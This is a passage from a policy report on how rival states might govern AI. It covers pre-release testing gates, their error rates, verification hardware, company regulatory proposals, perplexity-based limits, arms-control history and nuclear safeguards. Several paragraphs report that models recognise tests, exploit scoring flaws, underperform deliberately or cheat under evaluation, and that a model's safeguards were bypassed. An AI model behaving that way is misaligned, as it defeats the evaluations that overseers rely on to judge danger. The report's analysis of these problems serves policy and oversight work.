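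Another problem is the gap between a model's best performance and its reliable performance. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 80 per cent correctly every time across repeated tries and reworded versions. A test that allows one try per question would produce the first figure, which is close to the model's best performance, and miss the second, which reflects what it can do reliably.

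Tests used to grant permission have to measure a model's best performance on dangerous tasks, since a criminal needs only one good answer, and the worst performance of its safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting past a safeguard at least once when it holds 98 per cent of the time, even though that safeguard looks strong on a test with one attempt per question.

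Models can also distort their own results by behaving differently when they recognise a test, exploiting flaws in the scoring, or doing badly on purpose. Testers have some defences. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its test of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which another AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, and it uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Both defences relied on OpenAI's cooperation. A foreign tester would have to rely on model reasoning and checklist answers supplied by a rival.

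The November results therefore support MIRI's judgement in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluators have improved, but the capabilities they are trying to test double several times a year.

### How often a gate would be wrong

When few models are dangerous, even a fairly good test can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, of which 2 (5 per cent) are dangerous. The test detects 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 38 safe ones. In an average year, a permission rule based on this test would block 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, and let 0.4 dangerous models through. Only about 30 per cent of the blocked models would be dangerous.

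In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of those that the test detects and f the share of safe models that it flags, then the share of blocked models that are dangerous is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens when the pass mark or the mix of models changes.

| Case | Dangerous models missed per year | Safe models blocked per year | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
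|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 3.8 | 30% |
| Stricter pass mark: detects 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 0.1 | 11.4 | 14% |
| Looser pass mark: detects 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Original test, but 25% of models are dangerous | 2.0 | 3.0 | 73% |

A stricter pass mark reduces the number of dangerous releases but blocks more than a quarter of all safe models. Developers would complain, correctly, that most of the blocked models were safe. The complaint would be sharper between rival states, because each government would suspect the other of blocking its companies' models to gain time. The last row shows what is likely if more models acquire dangerous abilities. Refusals would then be easier to defend, but two dangerous models a year would still get through.

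The average of 0.4 also understates the problem over time. If each of the two dangerous models a year has a 20 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 36 per cent in a year and 89 per cent over five years. Anyone who downloads a released model's weights can keep them, so a regime with a gate would still have to plan for dangerous models in circulation. It would also need a rule on repeat attempts. A developer that could submit the same dangerous model three times would have about an even chance of getting it through, if the test's errors were independent each time.

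These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because no one has a large collection of models already known to be dangerous. To estimate the detection rate, a separate team could train models with a hidden ability and mix them with ordinary models, and the testers would try to pick them out. If they found 40 of 50, the true rate would probably lie between about 70 and 90 per cent. The exercise would measure how well testers find planted abilities, which may be easier to find than those that appear unplanned.

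### Proving that a test was genuine

A rival must also be able to believe the reported result. Besides the quality of the tests, Scher and Thiergart identified the practical difficulties of ensuring that testers examine the right model and keeping the process secure for both sides. The developer fears that foreign testers will steal the weights, while the testers fear that the developer will copy their questions and train the model to pass.

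A trusted execution environment could help with both. This is a sealed part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Some Nvidia chips already offer one. The two sides would first inspect and approve a testing program. The developer would load the encrypted weights and the testers would load their encrypted questions. The program would then run the test inside the sealed environment, calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, and release only the score and the fingerprint. An inspector could later check whether the model customers use has the same fingerprint. MIRI notes that this could catch a developer that submits a weaker model for testing.

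Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. As with location checks, a government that extracted the secret keys from a chip in its own data centre could use them to forge proof of a test that never happened. Running the test in a data centre that both sides trust would help, but none exists yet.

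Even a perfect fingerprint has limits. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint completely, and developers update their models often, so either every small update needs a new test or states must define how large a change can be before the old result lapses. A model with the same fingerprint can also do much more with better tools or more time to work on each problem, so the agreement would have to specify those conditions too.

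Cheating may be harder to hide from people than from hardware. An engineer who had helped swap one model for another would know about it, whatever the chip reported. Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective, had strong precedents and could support many kinds of claims. These methods work better in countries where employees can speak safely, which gives an advantage to the less open party. Scher and Thiergart also suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides might conduct the tests and reveal only the verdict, but this would need favourable advances in AI.

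### The case for waiting

The fullest recent argument that preparation must come first concerns American law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. The analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology who called the blueprint a sequence with unstated prerequisites examined what each provision would need to work.

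Much of what permission based on testing would need does not exist. The blueprint covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. There is no accepted measurement for the last two. Several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition. The analyst compared this with an American law of 2022 that requires companies to report critical cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as one. Negotiators from rival states would have less in common than those officials and would probably take longer.

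The blueprint also calls for independent assessors, but hardly any exist. The analyst questioned whether private firms should do this work at all. Certified private assessors make sense when there is too much work for a government, but only about five companies develop the most advanced models. Government testers could start sooner and would not rely on fees from the companies they test. An international regime could not simply copy this approach, because a national testing body is loyal to its own country and other states would discount its verdicts on that country's companies.

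The duty's effect depends on how many models the testers can handle. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and the analyst expected the cost of scarce experts to be the main constraint. In the example of 40 models, if the testers finished only 30 in time and the other 10 were released untested, the untested group would contain 0.5 dangerous models on average, and another 0.3 would be released from the tested group. Missing a quarter of the deadlines would therefore double the average number of dangerous releases, from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. The analyst suggested a limited extension as an alternative to automatic release.

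The measurements may favour those who design them. Under the blueprint, CAISI would work out its methods with the developers. The analyst warned that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. If states wrote such benchmarks into a treaty while the science was still immature, each government would press for definitions that its own companies could meet.

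The analyst worried mainly that Congress could quickly override state AI safety laws, while the federal system replacing them would take years to build, leaving a period with neither. The international equivalent would be a bargain in which countries gave up something that already worked, such as export controls or chip reports, in exchange for a system of test-based permission that did not yet work. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning, since its text would make the evaluation mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

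The analyst considered publishing reports the easiest testing duty to start, because companies' published frameworks and existing laws already provide templates. The argument for waiting is therefore strong for a binding gate but weak for a duty to run tests and report on them.

### Anthropic's proposal to let governments block releases

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework that took the opposite position on the central question. It called for mandatory independent tests, gave the government legal authority to block or delay a release, and set the computation threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (Quartz, 2026). Fines would rise with a company's global revenue. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, limited the power to four areas: biological weapons, cybersecurity,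 control over AI systems, and automated research. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Mandatory above a computation threshold |
| Tester | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | Independent assessors |
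| After a bad result | Developer decides, and must publish the findings and its response | Government may block or delay the release |
| Main weakness | A warning cannot stop an irreversible release | Wrong results have immediate legal force |

Anthropic's four areas overlap heavily with OpenAI's, so its gate would face the same shortage of measurements, and a wrong measurement would matter more. Its threshold, the same as the European Union's, is low by current standards, so testers would see many models that are not at the frontier. A smaller share of the models tested would therefore be dangerous, and a larger share of refusals would be mistaken.

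OpenAI's version has the opposite problem. Publishing a bad test result and holding the developer liable may deter ordinary carelessness, but as the Institute's analyst pointed out, neither can undo a catastrophe. Preventing catastrophes is the reason to require permission.

### Text prediction as a limit

In late November the two companies began to discuss a different kind of limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, and proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on that measure. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One possible milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

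Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If that figure uses natural logarithms, the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 50 per cent on (geometric) average.

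The measure is attractive for a regime because it produces one number, which testers can calculate on any text without inventing thousands of tasks. It also avoids part of the problem with a FLOP threshold, because a model that reaches the same loss with fewer operations would still be subject to the limit. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it much better than computation alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

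Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. One divides the passage into 130 tokens and scores 0.8 per token. The other divides it into 160 and scores 0.65, which would put it past Pachocki's window although it is no better at prediction. Measuring loss per word removes the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard. Rival governments, though, would have to negotiate each one.

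A more serious limitation is that the measure covers only pretraining. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training, including reinforcement learning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that new laws assumed larger pretraining runs would remain the way to get better models. Since GPT-5.3, OpenAI's pretraining scores have improved quickly again, so the measure may be more informative now than it was two years ago.

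On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the corresponding figures for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) and offered to collaborate. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, however, it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer near the limit could game it by deliberately training its model to predict certain texts badly while keeping the abilities it wanted.

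In the exchange, companies disclosed figures they used to keep secret, which is a step towards the duty to share results. But the companies produced both sets of figures themselves. For states to use such figures with one another, testers would need access to the model as it stood after pretraining, a fixed set of texts that no developer had seen, and a way to confirm that the later, more capable model came from the one they measured. Loss would be a poor sole pass mark and would work best as one of several reported figures.

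### The case against waiting

People learn to test models mainly by testing them. METR worked out its reasoning review and its checklist while evaluating an unreleased model, under the pressure of an approaching release. A testing body that waited for mature methods would have fewer chances to develop them. This is a good argument for testing early, but testers can learn the same lessons whether or not the results are binding.

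Delay is also risky if models become more dangerous in the meantime. METR estimates that Anthropic's research now advances at roughly double its earlier pace, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At double the pace, postponing the permission requirement by one year would allow as much progress as two years did before.

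The same speed makes tests go out of date. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold over two years of negotiation, and a pass mark chosen at the start would be useless by the time talks ended. States that wanted to require permission based on testing early would do better to agree on who may set and revise the tests than to write the tests into the treaty.

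Waiting until testing is mature also has no clear end, because nobody has defined maturity. Opponents of a permission requirement can always find another weakness in the tests, much as opponents of a complete nuclear test ban argued that explosions could be muffled. A fixed date is clearer, but governments can postpone it, as the European Union did with its rules for high-risk systems. States could instead define maturity by results. For example, they could require that testers find at least 80 per cent of planted dangerous abilities, and that teams from two countries usually reach the same verdict on the same model.

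Governments may also block models before anyone has agreed on a test. On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the US Commerce Department used export control powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that officials acted after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

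The episode suggests that delaying a formal gate may not keep governments from restricting releases in the meantime. Washington had just issued an order that gave it no power to approve or block releases, yet within two weeks it restricted one. It had no agreed pass mark, and foreign governments whose citizens lost access had no part in the decision. A gate with published rules would at least let developers and other states predict what triggers a block and what ends it.

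An early gate could be modest, blocking a model only if testers from two countries, working separately, both flag it. If their errors are independent, they would together detect 64 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe ones. In the example of 40 models, the gate would block about 1.7 a year, and 77 per cent of them would be dangerous, compared with 30 per cent for a single tester. It would miss 0.7 dangerous models a year, against 0.4 for a single tester and 2 with no gate. But two teams that used the same tests would share blind spots, so the improvement would depend on each country developing its own methods.

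## Rules on how AI is used

A rule on use needs none of the tests, assessors or pass marks that a system of prior approval depends on. Governments can agree on the wording at a single summit, and they have often done so decades before agreeing on anything harder. They usually add verification last, if at all. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements they examined provided no oversight.

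### Why states agree on use first

A ban on use places little burden on a state that intends to comply. The state can keep its laboratories, factories and stockpiles. It does not have to admit inspectors or reveal how far ahead or behind it is, a disclosure that makes chip counts awkward. It may also be promising only what it already intended to do.

The same features make the rule hard to check. Other states can count missile silos in peacetime because silos stand for years before anyone fires a missile, but a forbidden use of AI leaves nothing to count beforehand. The same model on the same chips could plan fuel deliveries in the morning and choose targets in the afternoon. An inspector at noon would see an ordinary data centre, so other states can only react after a violation.

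The prospect of a reaction can still deter. Suppose that breaking the rule would gain a state G, that other states would identify the breach with probability p, and that they would then impose a loss L. The state has reason to comply if

p × L > G

Suppose a state gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 50 if others identify the breach. If they identify nine breaches in ten, its expected loss is 45 and it should comply. If they identify one in ten, its expected loss is 5 and it gains by cheating. Poison gas is near the first case, because victims notice it and it leaves traces in bodies and soil. Military AI is nearer the second, because people under a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target, and the attacker owns the records that would show which.

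### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The control of chemical and biological weapons began with a ban on use and reached inspections 68 years later. Zanders (2025) showed in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the negotiators did not set out to ban use alone. In 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers concluded that limits on peacetime production would not stop the use of gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 largely agreed, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. The American delegation still secured a ban on use in the resulting treaty, but France refused to ratify the treaty because of its provisions on submarines.

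The United States tried again in May 1925, this time proposing a ban on poison gas exports at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. Under the ban, countries without a chemical industry could not have bought what their stronger neighbours could make. Delegates also lacked a good way to distinguish industrial chemicals from weapons. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy argued that an export ban mattered far less than a promise by all states not to wage chemical warfare. The conference dropped the trade rule and adopted a ban on use, which also covered bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence. This ban made the same demand of every state, whereas a limit on supply would have divided them into producers and buyers. Rules on chips have a similar disadvantage today.

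The Protocol entered into force in February 1928. It bound its parties only towards one another, so a government could still use gas against a state that had not joined. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. In effect the agreement banned first use, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Protocol had no provisions for verification and did not limit research, production or stockpiles.

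The Geneva Protocol's record in war is mixed. Italy, a party, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used gas in China. The major combatants of the Second World War held large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another, though fear of retaliation alone could explain that restraint. The United States had not ratified the Protocol either, because the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry had lobbied the Senate against it. It ratified only in 1975. Still, President Roosevelt declared in 1943 that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, so the norm evidently had some influence on a government outside the treaty.

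The Protocol did not prevent preparation for gas and germ warfare. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a secret decree established a Soviet biological weapons programme in 1928, the year the Protocol took effect. Ten years later Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the Soviet Union still adhered to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them. The Protocol permitted both the preparation and the retaliation he described.

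Governments also disagreed about what the ban covered. When the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, it maintained that the Protocol covered neither. In 1969, according to NTI, the UN General Assembly resolved by 80 votes to 3 that international law forbade armies to use any chemical or biological agent. Thirty-six countries abstained, and the United States rejected that reading of the treaty. A rule requiring "human control" of AI would be at least as open to dispute.

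### From use to possession

An attempt in the 1930s to ban the production of chemical and biological weapons failed. Progress came only after Britain proposed in 1969 that states deal with biological weapons separately. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a history published with the treaty text, the United States agreed because biological weapons posed "less intractable problems" than chemical weapons, and it saw no reason to delay a ban on them. Many armies kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack, and would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others had done so.

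Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) recounted in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention, partly because it found the controls inadequate, and China's representative called it a "sham".

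The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1971. At the end of that year, before anyone had signed, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Britain and the United States did not formally ask Moscow to end the programme until March 1990, after the director of one of its main laboratories had defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories. The talks on access ended without result in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military sites were still closed to outsiders.

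The realistic alternative to the convention was probably no convention, because Moscow supported it only once inspections were out of the text. Inspections would also have removed only some of the motives for the Soviet programme. One motive Zilinskas listed was distrust of President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. Mutual inspections might have eased that distrust. Soviet officials who toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. But Zilinskas also described a scientific lobby for the programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the Soviet Union lagged badly, and apparently concluded that the surest way to get it was to promise weapons. Inspections would not have changed that incentive, though they could have made the programme harder to hide.

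The 1972 convention also committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another 21 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires states to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 and declared an arsenal, yet its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

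| Agreement | What it banned | How others could check | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use in war, in effect first use | No provision | Italian gas attacks in Ethiopia |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and possession of biological weapons | Complaints to the Security Council | The Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Syrian attacks after 2013 |

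The later treaties had to ban weapons without banning the chemical and drug industries, and they did so by referring to purpose. The 1972 text forbids agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends. Zanders traced this approach to League committees that took up the technical questions raised in 1925. The approach would be harder to apply to AI. Several tons of nerve agent have no peaceful explanation, so quantity alone can reveal the purpose, but a model's weights don't reveal it because they are the same file whether a hospital or an army is using them.

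### The European Union's phased law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains all three kinds of obligation and phases them in. It began with bans on a short list of uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils.

Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began six months later. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Act does not require chips to be registered or developers to get permission before releasing these models.

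The last and most demanding stage covers high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system meets the law's requirements before selling it. The EU postponed this stage in July 2026, six days before the first part was due to apply.

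| Obligation | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
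| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Enforcement began later than the obligations, even where the dates did not change. Regulators could not issue fines for breaking the original bans until six months after the bans took effect, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year after their obligations began. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a legal technology publication, noted that the amendments kept the August 2026 date for the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those models.

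The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, says the rules were delayed because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late, and that without them companies would face much higher costs. A company legally required to make a system "accurate" or "robust" has to guess what is enough unless a standard sets out procedures that it can follow and an auditor can check. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also says the postponement was partly meant to allow standards to be ready before the requirements apply, and reports that work on the standards continues.

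Late standards were only part of the explanation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as one of ten packages proposed since February 2025 to simplify European law, on subjects from agriculture to defence. The Commission had suggested starting the high-risk duties once it judged that the standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. The legislators kept only the dates. This lets companies plan ahead, but the law does not guarantee that the standards will be finished in time.

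Delay also increases the number of systems that will escape the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years, although any system meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Chips made before a registry opens create a similar gap.

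Meanwhile the bans stayed in place, and the EU added to them. The new bans apply to companies that make AI systems as well as to people who misuse them. A company may not sell an image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the banned material unless it has reasonable safeguards. Whether safeguards are reasonable depends on current technical practice, so somebody has to test them. Rules on use that also cover the maker therefore tend to require testing, which still has few settled methods.

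The Act is a less useful precedent for relations between rival powers. It exempts military and national security uses, the uses Washington and Beijing most fear from each other. It also operates within a union that has courts, regulators and the power to fine.

### Candidates for an early international rule

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest rule to agree on. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, so the statement required no change in American practice. China's agreement was still useful because neither government can now openly hand the decision to a machine without contradicting the statement.

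The Lima statement covers the decision to launch but not the information a leader would base it on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to sort battlefield information for commanders faster and has integrating nuclear command as one of its priorities. Under the Lima wording, a president with a few minutes to act on a warning that software has filtered and ranked would still be in control. A fuller rule would also limit AI in early warning, where the armed forces have more to gain from using it and would probably resist the restriction.

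No instrument could confirm compliance in either case. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons given off by a Soviet missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz pointed out that AI has no comparable physical measurement. They thought it might be too early for arms control proper, and discussed confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. The two governments might begin by telling each other which steps between a warning and a launch order always require a person.

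Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are older and have made less progress. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Wan and colleagues observed that the states doing most to develop such weapons are the ones blocking progress. They recommended the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A group of willing states left the consensus forum, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaigners. That ban has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could establish a norm, but the states with the most advanced systems would probably not join.

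A requirement for human involvement, which the American and Chinese presidents reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen, may also fail to prevent the more common danger, that people defer to the machine. Wan and colleagues cited the missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count. According to a Military Times investigation, the likely cause was an AI targeting platform that had processed old data listing the school as a military compound. People were involved in that process but seem to have deferred to the platform. A stricter rule would need to specify what the officer must check and how much time the officer must have to check it.

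The broadest proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. Fewer than four weeks remain before that deadline, and governments have not reached such an agreement.

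The campaign's examples of possible red lines include two kinds of rule. Bans on AI control of nuclear launch, on mass surveillance and on AI that passes itself off as human are rules on use. A ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission concerns what a model can do, whatever its owner intends, so regulators would need tests to apply it. Calling all of these red lines makes the public message clear but obscures how much more preparation the second kind needs. Governments could adopt the nuclear rule this month, but the self-copying rule would have to wait until evaluators agree on how to measure it.

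### Whether early use rules help or replace harder ones

Supporters of early rules on use hope that small promises will get governments used to cooperating and give later negotiators something to build on. The 1925 Protocol is fairly good evidence for the second hope. Its delegates nearly left the subject to a later conference, but Switzerland and the United States objected. Since the disarmament conference of the 1930s failed to ban production, waiting for a complete agreement could easily have meant decades without any ban. The Protocol later supplied the legal basis for UN investigations of gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, and drafters borrowed its language when they made chemical warfare a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

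The evidence that the 1925 Geneva Protocol created a habit of cooperation is weaker. The next treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came 47 years later. Events outside the regime better explain the timing of the later treaties. Nixon had already decided to abandon biological weapons in 1969, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention followed the end of the Cold War.

Critics worry that an easy promise will take the place of a harder one, as the partial nuclear test ban reduced pressure for a complete ban. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention partly supports this worry. Its members waited until 1991, 16 years after it took effect, to set up a group of experts to study verification, and talks on a binding system of checks failed in 2001. By then, those who wanted inspections had little to offer in exchange. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons before the treaty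 took effect, so it could not trade them for access to Soviet laboratories. Some developing countries wanted freer trade in biotechnology in return for accepting visits and declarations, according to NTI.

Whether to agree on a rule about AI use early depends largely on what a government gives up to obtain it. The United States and China made the Lima statement without dropping any demand for chip reports or tests, and delaying such a rule until those are ready would be foolish. But relaxing export controls or abandoning talks on testing in return for a promise about battlefield AI that it cannot check would be a bad bargain for either side.

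The European law was better protected against this kind of substitution because it put its bans and harder duties in one text, with a date for each. When the EU wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, it had to pass a new law and publish its reasons. Governments that adopt a use rule by itself can postpone the other obligations by not scheduling further talks.

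## Nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They developed in the opposite order from controls on chemical and biological weapons, beginning in 1961 with reports and inspections at a handful of small reactors. Governments did not agree until 1997 to give inspectors a routine way to look for work that a state had left out of its reports. Safeguards are the longest-running example of a regime in which states started with declarations and added powers later.

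### From small reactors to whole countries

In March 1946 consultants to the US government warned that inspections of separate national nuclear programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard". Washington then proposed a more ambitious plan, in which an international authority would itself control the dangerous stages of nuclear work. The UN commission that debated the plan stopped functioning in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Governments later agreed to inspections much like those the consultants had thought too weak.

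The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Its first safeguards document, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. A new system in 1965, with additions over the next three years, covered large reactors and the plants that make and reprocess fuel. Both systems applied to particular reactors or shipments, often because the supplier had made inspection a condition of sale. A state could therefore run other reactors without inspection.

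The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, shifted safeguards from individual items to whole countries. Every member without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee open to all IAEA members drafted a model agreement in nine months, and the agency published it in 1972. Agreements based on this model are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, had no such duty, although all five later offered some facilities for inspection.

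Under these agreements inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg, it should hold 320 kg. If inspectors measure 317 kg, either 3 kg is missing or the instruments are slightly inaccurate. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in time for other states to react. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and for plutonium it is 8 kg. Inspectors use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits.

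### Correct and complete

An audit of this kind tests whether a state's declaration is correct (everything on the list is where the state says it is) but not whether it is complete (the list leaves nothing out). A state with three declared reactors and a secret fourth could pass every audit of the three.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour has a secret plant. Audits of the declared stock would come out clean whether or not the plant exists, so ten years of clean audits leave the chance at 10 per cent. If inspectors can also search for undeclared work, and each year's search has a 30 per cent chance of finding the plant if it exists, three years without a find lower the chance to just under 4 per cent.

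The 1972 model covered both tests in principle, because its opening paragraphs applied safeguards to all nuclear material, but its detailed procedures were much narrower. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written at US national laboratories, describes the gaps. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared plants. States did not have to account for uranium at the mining stage or report research and manufacturing that involved no nuclear material. They had to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so a state could legally build almost the whole plant without declaring it.

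The IAEA could ask for a special inspection outside a state's declared sites, but its staff came to see this as a confrontation that needed a compelling case. Rosenthal and colleagues suggested that everyone tacitly expected intelligence services to report any secret programme. The services did not, even in the year before the 1991 Gulf War, when several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its uranium enrichment programme.

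### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

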